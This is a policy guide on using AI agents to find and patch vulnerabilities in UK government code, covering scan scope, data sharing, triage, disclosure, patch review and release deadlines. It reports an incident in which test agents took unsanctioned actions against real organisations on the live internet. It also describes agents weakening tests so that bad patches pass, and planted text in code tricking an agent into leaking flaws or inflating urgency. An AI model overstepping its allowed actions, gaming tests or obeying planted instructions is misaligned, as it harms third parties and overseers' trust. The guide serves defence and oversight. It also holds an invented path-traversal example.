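NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises giving the AI access only to a test or development environment if possible, inside a sandbox and through an account with only the permissions it needs. Network access deserves particular care, and a department that scans its own code seldom needs to give an agent open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents involved in actions against real people and organisations in its July 2026 tests had open internet access, and that some of their safety filters were off. Willison (2026) quotes the technical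 paper, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July.

System owners can authorise scans only of systems they control. In the UK, probing someone else's computer without permission can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, even if the aim is to help. For example, if a benefits website uses another department's login service, an agent also needs that department's permission to follow a flaw into the service. The two owners should agree on this before the scan. Otherwise, the agent should stop at the boundary and report what it has found.

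The supervisor also has to choose what to scan first, and can't choose well without a list of the systems the department runs. SQ Magazine lists identifying assets among the five principles in the NCSC's vulnerability management guidance. A sensible order starts with systems where a breach would do the most harm and where a team is ready to fix what the agent finds.

The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* sets minimum standards for public code that can help identify such teams. Each repository must have a named owner, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, a triage process and agreed times for fixing serious flaws. Without these, a finding may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. But neglected code is often the most dangerous, so a department shouldn't leave it unscanned for long. Under the guidance, leaders should staff neglected systems properly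 or retire them.

### Which code may go to an outside company

Public code is the easiest to share, because the supplier could read it anyway. The scan results are more sensitive, because a supplier that runs the scan may hold a list of the department's weaknesses. The contract should therefore cover the results as well as the code.

Some organisations have responded to AI by making their code private. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that NHS England ordered the closure of several hundred public repositories in early May 2026, fearing that AI would speed up the discovery of flaws. The paper criticises NHS England for publishing no analysis of the threat and no evidence that closure would deprive attackers of a meaningful advantage. Later that month, UK government guidance told departments to keep code open by default, arguing that closing a repository does not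 fix its flaws and that attackers may already have copies.

The guidance acknowledges that access to source code gives attackers a modest advantage, which may grow as AI improves. A department can therefore keep particular code closed if it explains who the attacker would be, what they would gain from publication and how that would lead to harm. For code that stays open, the best protection is to scan it before attackers do and fix the flaws quickly.

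NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to check their legal obligations before they use an online AI service that may receive private code. In a UK department, the system owner should decide separately whether to send private code to such a service, with advice from the CISO, the data protection officer and lawyers. They need to know how long the supplier keeps the code and results, whether it trains models on them, which of its staff can read them and which countries' authorities could demand them. Staff should also remove passwords and personal data before sending anything.

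A department can reduce the risk by choosing where the model runs. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes MDASH, a system that selected US agencies can preview in Microsoft's government cloud. It uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. The agency still has to trust Microsoft, but its code can stay in a cloud built for government work. A department could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The pilot's conclusion that many models scan code about equally well makes this option more attractive, but the pilot covered only public code.

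RUSI predicts that most organisations will use commercial tools, except those with highly classified or extremely sensitive code. The US has nevertheless used an outside company's model on such systems. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* cites an Associated Press report that Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise with intelligence agencies.

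Relying on a foreign supplier creates another risk. Stan quotes a UK minister as saying "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" when the government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence. A department should therefore know how it would continue a scan if the supplier withdrew the model partway through.

### Confirming and ranking the findings

A security analyst should confirm each finding, with help from a developer who knows the service. The analyst should not be the person who designed the scan, because people tend to defend their own tools. To confirm a finding, the analyst should establish that:

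- the faulty code is in the version that the department actually runs
- an attacker could reach it
- the attack works on a test copy or, where testing would be unsafe, a second person can trace each step of it in the code.

The analyst should also test any safeguard that the agent used as a reason to downgrade a finding. The safeguard may be documented but not in place, or a developer may later remove it without knowing that the lower rating depends on it. The record should link the finding to the safeguard, so that removing the safeguard reopens the finding.

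Once the analyst confirms a flaw, the analyst and the system owner should rank it together. The analyst knows how easily someone could exploit the flaw, and the system owner knows whom it would hurt. If they disagree, the risk owner should decide.

Ranking findings one at a time can leave serious flaws too low on the list. Suppose one weakness reveals the usernames of benefits staff and another allows unlimited guesses at their passwords. Each might look moderate, but together they could let an attacker into thousands of claims. Staff should rank a chain of flaws as one item, by the harm the whole chain could do. One pilot team used an AI stage to look for such chains, which was a good way to find them.

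### How many people the checking needs

The official accounts don't give the average time it took to check a finding. If each check took two hours, checking all 1,352 findings would take 2,704 hours. At 30 productive hours a week, that is about 90 person-weeks, or roughly two years' work for one person. If the 18 departments split the work evenly, each would have about 75 findings to check, which would take about five person-weeks.

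The total depends on the assumptions. If the 1,352 were all confirmed vulnerabilities and half of the original candidates were false, people would have needed about 180 person-weeks to check 2,704 candidates. Checking also costs more than searching. At £50 an hour for an analyst's time, a two-hour check costs £100, about three times what the first pilot spent on tokens per finding.

A department could probably manage five person-weeks of checking once, but regular scans keep producing new findings to check. If an agent reports 50 findings a week and two analysts check 15 each, the backlog grows by 20 a week.

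| Time since the scans began | Findings received | Findings checked | Findings waiting | Wait for the newest finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 30 | 20 | Under a week |
| 10 weeks | 500 | 300 | 200 | Nearly 7 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 1,300 | 780 | 520 | Over 17 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 2,600 | 1,560 | 1,040 | Nearly 35 weeks |

The last column assumes that analysts work through the findings in order. If they check the most urgent first, they will get to serious findings sooner but may never reach those at the bottom of the list. The agent's first estimate of urgency then determines which findings a person ever sees.

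The same people also have other work to do. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. If installing those updates cut the analysts' capacity from 30 checks a week to 20, the backlog would grow by 30 a week instead of 20.

With a third analyst, the team could check 45 findings a week, still fewer than the 50 that arrive. With a fourth, it could check 60 and reduce the backlog by 10 a week, so a backlog of 200 would take 20 weeks to clear. A department that can't hire should narrow the scan or pause it. During a pause, an attacker may find a flaw that the agent would have reported. But unread findings don't help the department fix flaws, and they add to a list that could leak. The CISO should set a maximum backlog in advance, and the supervisor should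 pause new scans when the backlog reaches it.

### What a filter may discard

AI can shorten the queue of findings that people must check by discarding those that look false, but it will sometimes discard a real flaw. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 findings, of which 200 are real. A filter that removes 80% of the false findings and 5% of the real ones would discard 640 false findings and 10 real flaws, leaving 350 to check. If each check takes two hours, the filter saves 1,300 hours.

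That may be a worthwhile trade-off, especially if the team would never have reached most of the 1,000, but it is a bad one if the ten include the flaw that exposes medical assessments. Filters are also likely to make related mistakes. A model that lacks information about how carers use the benefits website may discard every finding that involves their accounts.

Checking a sample of what the filter discards helps, but the sample needs to be large. In this example, a random sample of 50 from the 650 discarded candidates would miss all ten real flaws about 45% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, staff would need to check about 170, which would take about a quarter of the time saved. They can make better use of a small sample by taking more of it from the most sensitive services. They can also run the filter on real flaws that the department has already fixed, to see which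 ones it discards.

The risk owner should approve the filter's settings, because discarding a finding amounts to accepting the risk that it is real. The department should keep discarded findings for a while, in case a better model or news of an attack gives staff a reason to look again.

### Protecting the list of unfixed flaws

A list of known, unfixed flaws is more dangerous than the code it describes. It shows where the code is weak and may include a working attack for each flaw, which could save an attacker weeks of work. The CISO should own the list and decide who may see it.

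| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Developers | Flaws in the service they are fixing |
| Analysts | All the findings assigned to them, with working attacks if needed |
| System owner | All flaws in their own service, without the working attacks |
| Risk owner and accounting officer | The number, age and severity of unfixed flaws, and details of any they must decide on |
| Central cyber team | Totals, and details of flaws that other departments may share |
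| AI supplier | Only what it needs to run the scan, for a period fixed by contract |
| Defence agent | The findings it is working on |

The last row matters because hidden instructions in the code could trick an agent that sees the whole list into leaking it, whereas an agent that sees a single finding has much less to reveal.

The department should keep the list of flaws away from the systems it describes, so that someone who breaks into the benefits website doesn't also find the flaws in the other systems. It should log each time someone opens or copies an entry, and investigate large downloads. Staff should store working attacks separately and delete them once the fix is in place and nobody needs them for testing. Findings also leak during ordinary work, through email attachments, screenshots in chats and slides for board meetings.

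When code is public, anyone can learn of a flaw from a proposed change with a title like "add missing ownership check". Developers should therefore prepare the fix in a private copy of the repository and publish it only once it is running on the live service. Attackers can still work out the flaw from the published fix, which endangers anyone else who runs the same code, possibly including other governments. Canada's public notification service, for example, grew out of code that the UK published.

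### Telling the software's maker

An agent may also find a flaw in a commercial product or a library that outsiders maintain. The department usually can't fix such a flaw properly by itself, and thousands of other organisations may have it too. By default, the department should tell the maker privately and give it time to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the details. Ninety days is a common limit.

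The CISO should decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker, after an analyst has confirmed the flaw and staff have checked that the maker doesn't already know about it. The system owner shouldn't be able to block a report because it might embarrass the service or annoy a supplier. Confirmation matters even more for outside software, since sending hundreds of unchecked AI findings to a volunteer who maintains a library only moves the backlog to someone with less help. The report should explain the flaw without revealing which government systems have it. While the maker works on a patch, the department can mitigate the flaw and warn other departments through the central team.

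If a software maker doesn't reply to a report of a flaw, a national response team can often help. NIS2 requires each EU country to appoint one to coordinate between the people who find flaws and the makers who have to fix them. The official accounts of the UK pilots don't mention whether anyone found flaws in outside software or reported them to its makers.

### When a government keeps a flaw secret

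Intelligence agencies sometimes want to keep a flaw secret so they can use it to spy on hostile states, terrorists or criminals. The US and the UK have formal processes for deciding whether to tell the maker, and in both the default is to disclose the flaw.

The US process is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current public charter dates from 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). Other agencies with an interest in the flaw then have five working days to argue for disclosing or withholding it. A board with members from departments such as Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense weighs the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the public. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reconsiders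 each withheld flaw every year. The charter excludes simple configuration mistakes and allows exceptions for sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners.

GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its Equities Process in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first and sends difficult cases to a more senior board. The head of the NCSC chairs a committee that oversees the process, and an independent commissioner reviews how it works. GCHQ reconsiders withheld flaws at least once a year. Some flaws don't go through the process, including those in products their makers no longer support.

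Withholding a flaw also leaves the government's own services exposed. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, using a technique that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Critics blamed the NSA for keeping the flaw secret for so long, though its defenders could reply that the victims had time to patch.

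The case for secrecy depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. In 2017, RAND researchers estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% for a different set of flaws. Both estimates predate AI that can search code at scale. If attackers can now run similar models on the same software, rediscovery is probably faster, and an annual review may be too slow.

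Departments that accept help with scanning should ask who may receive their findings. The NCSC, which worked on the first UK pilot, is part of GCHQ, and the NSA takes part in the US Treasury's new clearinghouse. Both have defensive duties, and nothing in the pilot's published account suggests that anyone withheld a flaw. Even so, before the scan, a department should agree in writing whether an intelligence agency may delay a report to a software maker.

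The department should also insist on a mitigation for its own systems during any such delay. If secrecy prevents even that, the officials who chose to withhold the flaw should answer for any breach that exploits it, in a closed hearing if necessary.

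## Reviewing patches written by AI

Once an analyst has confirmed a flaw, an agent can write a patch within minutes, and a developer then has to decide whether to accept it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) define a successful patch as one that removes the cause of the flaw without breaking the software in *SoK*, their November review of what AI can do in vulnerability research. They call passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient". They treat judging patches as a separate task from writing them, and found that researchers had measured judging less than any other task in the review.

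### What the reviewer must establish

The reviewer should first confirm that the flaw is real by running the attack on an unpatched test copy. An attack that fails there will also fail after the patch, which would make a useless patch look successful.

The reviewer then has to find the mistake in the code that makes the attack possible (the root cause) and check that the patch removes it everywhere it occurs. The service must also still work for its legitimate users.

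Finally, the tests have to be meaningful, which the reviewer can quickly check by running them on both the old and new code. A test for the flaw should fail on the old code and pass on the new, while a test of ordinary behaviour should pass on both. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, adds that the reviewer must judge whether the agent's explanation matches what the code does.

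### A patch that blocks one attack

In this invented example, a benefits website keeps its blank forms in one folder and uses this function to send a visitor the form they ask for:

```python
def read_form(name):
    path = os.path.join("/srv/forms", name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

An attacker asks for a form called `../claims/letters.db`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so the website sends the attacker a database of claimants' letters. The agent writes a patch and a test:

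```python
def read_form(name):
    if ".." in name:
        raise NotAllowed()
    path = os.path.join("/srv/forms", name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()

def test_attack_blocked():
    with pytest.raises(NotAllowed):
        read_form("../claims/letters.db")
```

The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, but the flaw is still there. If a file name starts with a slash, `os.path.join` ignores the forms folder, so an attacker can ask for `/srv/claims/letters.db` and get the same database. The patch also stops visitors from downloading a form named `appeal..2026.pdf`.

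The root cause is that the function lets visitors choose any file on the server. A better patch works out where the file really is and refuses to send anything from outside the folder:

```python
def read_form(name):
    folder = Path("/srv/forms").resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise NotAllowed()
    return path.read_bytes()
```

The reviewer should still look for the same mistake elsewhere, for instance in a function that sends out leaflets.

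AI models make this kind of mistake on real flaws too. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes patches for a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs. The toolkit passed visitors' text to a component that could run it as code. Two models often neutralised certain characters in the text but kept the dangerous component. A correct fix would have replaced that component with a restricted one.

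### The AI Cyber Challenge

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 was the first large public test of AI patching. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems looked for them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were in Java programs and that the six found in C programs went unpatched.

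Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later studied the teams' code and the contest's records in a separate review with the same short title, *SoK*. They report that the final lasted about 143 hours. They also ran an experiment on the 63 planted flaws, using two simpler patching agents and a model that had been available to the contestants. A program first checked that each patch compiled, stopped the known attack and passed the project's tests. Two experts then checked whether it was correct.

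Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but the experts rejected 20 of them. They also rejected 26 of the other agent's 57. Their review took about one person-week per agent, or roughly 45 minutes per patch, and cost far more than the $120 to $220 the researchers spent on the models.

Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by capping the number of times a loop could run instead of fixing the reason it never ended. Others fixed the file named in the crash report but missed the copy of the code that the program used. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another introduced a memory leak. In a network tool, patches used the length stated in a data packet without checking it, because the agent didn't know which lengths the program had already verified.

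The contest's best systems did better. About 16% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were wrong, as were about 21% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Another team, Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches, though Zhang and colleagues think this was partly due to its strict filtering of patches and partly to which flaws it patched. The more accurate teams tested each patch against several attacks, had a model criticise it, or used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find failures.

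AI patching has since become much cheaper and more widely used. Each finalist had up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. By June 2026, the company RunSybil had reproduced top results from the contest for $600 with models anyone could use, according to a post cited by Lbath and colleagues. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that only 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, which writes and checks patches for selected partners, had to be rolled back.

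That figure is impressive, but rollbacks reflect only the defects that somebody noticed. If a patch leaves a flaw open and causes no other trouble, nobody has a reason to reverse it. Human developers also make mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from AI. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

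### Later evidence on patches that pass tests

More recent studies also found that patches can pass tests without being correct. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of 51 patches that its tool wrote and that had stopped the known attack. A third of them broke something the program was supposed to do. Another third had the same effect as the developers' repair, and the rest stopped the attack safely but did less than the developers' repair.

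*PatchBench* (2026) measured the effect of also checking whether patched programs produce the correct output from harmless inputs. Without this check, agents appeared to fix 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points more of the flaws than they had. The gap was 9.4 points for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, so the check is still needed with newer models.

Maintainers' decisions are another measure of patch quality. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme that combines AI with human review, and every fix that another agent had adapted for older versions of the Linux kernel. Maintainers may reject a correct patch because of its style or timing, so the 69% probably understates how many were correct.

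The least favourable figures come from 1Password, a password software company. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 write patches for six recently disclosed flaws, chosen because a full fix needed changes in several places. Of the 6,080 patches they analysed, 26.0% were clean fixes and 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed something else. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, most of these failures, 49.3% of all patches, left at least one way to attack. 1Password counts only 17% of patches as robust fixes, because many of the others blocked the route to the flaw without removing it.

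The models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when given carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it, but only 15% of the time when the information about either was wrong. An analyst who records the wrong cause during triage can therefore lead the agent to write a bad patch.

These percentages are rough. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, points out from the study's own account of its methods that the two models also graded the patches, and that their grades matched human reviewers' only 65.9% of the time. The study also did not compare the models with human developers fixing the same flaws. It is useful evidence that AI still struggles with complicated fixes, but it does not show how often AI fails on routine ones. Both companies have since released newer models.

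*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains why so many bad patches pass the usual automatic checks. These checks repeat the known attack, run the developers' tests and try variations on the attack. All three depend on particular inputs, so a patch can pass them and still let an attacker reach the flaw by another path. Expert review is usually reliable, but it is too slow for the number of flaws that AI now finds.

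### Evidence to supply with each patch

Reviewers can work faster if the evidence arrives with the patch. A department could require the following for any patch that a person must approve.

| Evidence | What it helps the reviewer judge | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the attack on the old and new versions | Whether the flaw was real and the known attack now fails | A test system the agent cannot change |
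| The root cause, and every other place where the same mistake occurs | Whether the fix is complete | The agent, with a code search the reviewer can repeat |
| The exact lines changed, with changes to tests shown separately | Whether the agent did more than it needed to, or weakened a check | The code repository |
| Results of tests that existed before the patch | Whether ordinary functions still work | The department's test system |
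| Results of variations on the attack | Whether there is another way in | A fuzzing tool, or a tester who has not seen the patch |
| Differences in how the two versions answer ordinary requests | What has changed for users | Automatic comparison on invented data |
| What nobody has tested, and what the patch assumes | What risk remains | The agent's draft, with the reviewer's additions |

Tests shouldn't come only from the model that wrote the patch, because the same misunderstanding can affect both. The agent in the forms example treated two dots as the problem, so it blocked them and then tested for them. An agent allowed to edit existing tests could also make a bad patch pass by weakening them. Dykstra calls this kind of evidence "self-attestation" and suggests three ways to avoid it. The department can use tests or analysis tools that the agent did not write, prevent the agent from controlling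 the tests, logs and approval rules, and have a separate person or tool try to prove the patch wrong.

A second model may share the first one's weaknesses, and it also makes mistakes of its own. Lbath and colleagues report that, on a test of real vulnerability fixes, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. That is good enough for deciding which patches need a closer look, but the two still differed on about one patch in seven.

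Fuzzing the program and comparing its two versions are better additions because neither relies on a model's assessment of the patch. Meta (2025) built both checks into AutoPatchBench, its public test for AI repair tools. Old government services may have few tests, so staff may need to write some before they let an agent patch the code. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running them rather than only reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

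The agent's explanation of its patch is useful but can be too persuasive. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real flaws. Both patches had passed the tests. Participants considered correctness, but they also favoured patches that explained the fix clearly, kept the original functions and looked easy to install. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two AI-generated patches, and some participants switched to it.

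Most participants were students, and the experiment measured which patch they preferred rather than whether they could spot a bad one. Still, it supports Ghanem's advice to read the code before the agent's explanation, and suggests that reviewers should apply the same checks whether a person or an AI wrote the patch.

### Approving code that nobody fully understands

A reviewer may understand the function the agent changed but not the twenty-year-old payment system that calls it. Dykstra argues that partial understanding of a system is normal in software security, and that the important question is whether anyone can account for the gaps. He sets six conditions for doing so. Someone must state what they understand and what they are assuming, support this with evidence others can inspect, and name who is responsible. They must also record what remains unknown, make sure the right people can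 act on the information, and keep it up to date as the system changes.

For the forms patch, an approval that meets these conditions could be short:

> This patch stops visitors from reading files outside the forms folder. I read the change and ran both attacks on the test copy. I am assuming every file in the folder is meant to be public. Nobody has tested the mobile app, which uses the same function. The system owner has accepted that gap until Friday. If form downloads fail, the engineer on duty should restore the previous version. This approval lapses if anyone changes the function or moves the folder.

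Writing down what nobody tested takes a few minutes and could prompt someone to check whether staff have been saving drafts in the public folder. The note also helps protect the reviewer from becoming what Dykstra calls a "liability sink", much like Elish's crumple zone, by making it harder to claim later that the reviewer vouched for everything.

Dykstra presents this as a framework rather than a finished method and reports no trial of it. Reviewers could easily start copying the same note onto every patch. The framework also doesn't specify how much ignorance is acceptable, so a department needs its own minimum. A sensible one is that reviewers must be able to explain, in their own words, why the attack used to work and why it no longer does, even if they don't understand the whole system.

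### How many bad patches get through two checks

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 200 patches, of which 20 are defective. Tests catch 70% of the defective patches, or 14. Reviewers then catch 60% of the remaining 6, or 3.6 on average, so the department releases about 2.4 of the 20 defective patches.

This depends on reviewers catching 60% of the defects that the tests missed, which may be the hardest to see. If a department measured its reviewers on all 20 defective patches, catching 12 would also give a rate of 60%. But if all 12 were among the 14 that the tests had already caught, the reviewers would add nothing and the department would release the other 6 defective patches. If the 12 included all 6 that the tests had missed, it would release no defective patches.

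| Share of the remaining 6 that reviewers catch | Defective patches released |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 5.4 |
| None | 6 |

Reviewers tend to miss the same defects as the tests when they and the test writers rely on the same information. For example, if neither group knows that carers log in on behalf of claimants, neither will notice that a patch locks carers out. Reviewers may also read less carefully once they see that every test has passed.

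The 1Password study contains an example of a shared mistake. The Linux developers' first fix for one of the flaws had a small bug, which they corrected in their next change. The models repeated that bug in 248 of their patches, according to flyingpenguin. The AI graders had instructions to treat the first fix as correct, and they caught the bug in only 24 of those patches.

The example's starting figures may be optimistic, because only 6 of the 186 patches that reach reviewers, about 3%, are defective. For the two leading teams in DARPA's contest, the share was 16% to 21%. At that rate, 200 patches sent to reviewers would include 32 to 42 defective ones, and reviewers who caught 60% of them would release 13 to 17. At the Defense Factory's rollback rate, by contrast, a department would have to reverse about one patch in 200. A department would need to measure its own patches to know where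 it falls in this range.

A department can start by evaluating its tests. In *DeepDiff* (2026), researchers made small changes to developers' correct patches to produce wrong ones, then used them to evaluate an automatic patch checker. Their collection of 630 patches included 496 altered ones. A department could alter its own patches for past flaws in the same way and count how many of the wrong patches its tests catch. The wrong patches that pass the tests would also be useful for evaluating reviewers.

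The example also leaves out correct patches that the tests or reviewers wrongly reject. Each mistaken rejection leaves a flaw open for longer, so stricter checking isn't always safer.

### When to add a second reviewer

If a second reviewer also caught 60% of the remaining defects, the department would release about one defective patch instead of 2.4. But at 45 minutes per patch, reviewing all the remaining patches again would take about 137 hours, or 95 hours per extra defect caught. If the 30 riskiest patches contained half of the remaining defects, reviewing only those would take about 22 hours, or an average of 31 hours per extra defect caught.

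A second reviewer is therefore most useful for a patch that:

- changes login, payments, permissions or encryption
- affects code that many services share
- fixes a flaw whose cause is far from where the attack shows up
- alters or removes an existing test or security check
- fixes a flaw that staff can't safely reproduce
- depends on specialist knowledge that the first reviewer lacks.

The second reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the first reviewer's, because someone who knows that a colleague has approved a patch may check it less carefully. It also helps if the second reviewer has different knowledge from the first. For a patch to the letters page, two security specialists may both miss a problem with carers' accounts that a developer who has worked on the helpline's software might spot. If the reviewers disagree, they should settle the question with a new test if they can,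 instead of deferring to whoever is more senior.

### When to refuse

A reviewer should refuse a patch if the attack doesn't work on the old version, since there may be nothing to fix. They should also refuse it if they can't explain the root cause, if the only tests came from the agent, or if the agent changed an existing test without a good reason. If a patch rewrites three hundred lines to correct one missing check, the reviewer should send it back unless the agent or a developer can show that the other changes are necessary. Extra changes take time to review and may hide a new flaw.

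Lack of time is also a good reason to refuse approval. A reviewer who has ten minutes for a patch that needs an hour should record that they could not review it, rather than approve it with a note of concern that may go unread.

A reviewer who refuses a patch should give a reason that the agent or a developer can act on, such as "a name starting with a slash still opens the claims database". The agent can then try again, but after two or three failures a developer should take over, because the agent may keep finding new ways to pass the tests without fixing the flaw. The flaw stays open in the meantime, so the reviewer should tell the system owner about every refusal. Until a good patch is ready, the system owner could turn off downloads from the forms page and post the forms to anyone who asks.

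## Releasing fixes under deadline and reversing them

Once a reviewer has accepted a patch, someone has to put it on the live service. The flaw stays unfixed until then, but release is also when a bad patch can first hurt the public.

### Who may release a patch

Many organisations sort changes to live systems by the approval they need. A standard change is a routine change that staff have approved in advance, so an agent can install it within set limits. A normal change needs its own approval, usually from the system owner after discussion by a change advisory board, which is a regular meeting of technical and service staff. An emergency change is one that can't wait for the board's next meeting.

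Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, expects large organisations to struggle with three-day deadlines, particularly if a board that meets every Tuesday must approve their fixes. A flaw that appears on a Wednesday needs a fix by Saturday, before the board meets again.

In an emergency, fewer people should make the same release decision in less time. The CISO or the analyst on duty can declare the emergency, because they know the threat. The system owner or a named deputy then approves the release by phone, and an engineer carries it out. The paperwork can wait until the next day, but the tests and the check that rollback works shouldn't be skipped, and the person who wrote the patch shouldn't approve it. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, Theresa Lanowitz, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, recommends that teams decide in advance who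 is responsible for discovery, deployment and approvals.

An agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency. If its urgency rating alone could move a patch into the faster procedure, a wrong rating would let the patch skip some human checks, and an attacker could cause a wrong rating by planting text in the code.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, the new version goes to a few servers or visitors first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an engineer patches one of the tax portal's ten servers. Software compares its errors, speed and failed logins with those of the other nine. It should also compare the share of people who finish a tax return after starting one, since a patch can break a form without causing an error message. If the patched server does much worse, the software restores the old version without waiting for human approval. The system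 owner should set the thresholds for this beforehand.

Health checks catch faults that affect everyone but often miss those that affect only a few people. Suppose the portal has 20,000 visitors a day, and one in 500 is filing a final return for a relative who has died. If the first stage covers 5% of visitors for two hours, about 83 people will use the patched version, and the chance that any of them is filing such a return is only 15%. Running the first stage for a whole day would raise the chance to about 86%, but would use up a third of a three-day deadline. Testing the patch before release with an invented account of that kind is quicker.

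Staging also reduces the risk of attack less than it seems to, because an attacker can still get in through the tenth server after the other nine are patched. If criminals are already using the flaw, each stage should be short, and a mitigation should cover all ten servers until the last one is patched.

Automatic rollback has a similar weakness, because it puts the flaw back on the live service. An attacker who knows this might flood the patched server with faulty requests to make it look broken and trigger a rollback. If attackers are already using the flaw, the system owner should therefore decide beforehand what the portal will roll back to, which could be the old version behind a strict firewall rule or a page telling visitors that the service is closed.

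### Changes that cannot be rolled back

Data is often harder to restore than code, which is usually easy to roll back. Suppose a patch changes how the portal stores bank details. An engineer releases it at 2 a.m., and at 10 a.m. somebody notices that refunds are going to the wrong accounts. By then 3,000 people have filed returns in the new format, which the old code can't read. Restoring the 2 a.m. backup would delete their returns, and it wouldn't recover the refunds.

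Developers can avoid much of this by separating the database change from the security fix. They first add the new storage alongside the old and write every return to both. Once the new version has worked for a few weeks, they delete the old storage. Until then, staff can go back to the old version without losing anything. The deletion can't be reversed, but it can wait for the normal procedure because it is no longer part of the security fix.

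Some fixes cannot be reversed. Staff may have to revoke a stolen encryption key, for example, and everything that depended on it will stop working. The risk owner should approve such a change in person, after staff have shown on a test machine that they can restore a recent backup. If the change goes wrong, the team will have to repair the new version instead of returning to the old one, so people who can make those repairs should be on duty when the change goes live.

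### The deadlines in CISA's directive

CISA's binding operational directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the strictest deadlines for a government's own systems. CISA issued it on 10 June, shortly after Executive Order 14409, and it replaced two earlier directives. It is compulsory for US federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems.

The directive sets each deadline by four factors: exposure, known exploitation, automation and the attacker's degree of control. A flaw counts as known to be exploited if it is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the other three. A system is exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network, wherever it physically is. A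 flaw is automatable if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding a target to breaking in. An attacker has total control if they can make the software do anything, or can read all the information on the system.

The guide lists all sixteen combinations of the four factors, which reduce to five outcomes.

| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with forensic triage | In the catalogue and giving total control, and also exposed, automatable or both |
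| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in the catalogue or giving total control, but not both |
| 14 days | In the catalogue with at most one other factor; or outside the catalogue, exposed, and either automatable or giving total control |
| 60 days | Outside the catalogue, and either exposed with no other factor or automatable on a system that isn't exposed |
| Next major upgrade or rebuild | Outside the catalogue, not exposed and not automatable |

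Any three factors are therefore enough to trigger the three-day deadline, though several news reports and legal summaries mention only flaws with all four. Forensic triage means examining the system for signs that an attacker has already got in. Agencies need to do this because, as CISA put it in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". The directive is vague about what triage involves, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) expects it to be mainly a search of logs and similar records for known traces of an attack.

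CISA publishes assessments of every factor except exposure, but only for flaws listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. Officials would have to assess a flaw in their agency's own code themselves, such as the one in the benefits letters page. That flaw is exposed and automatable, so if it gives an attacker partial control, the deadline is 14 days. But if the system holds only letters, an official could argue that the flaw discloses everything on it, which counts as total control and cuts the deadline to three days.

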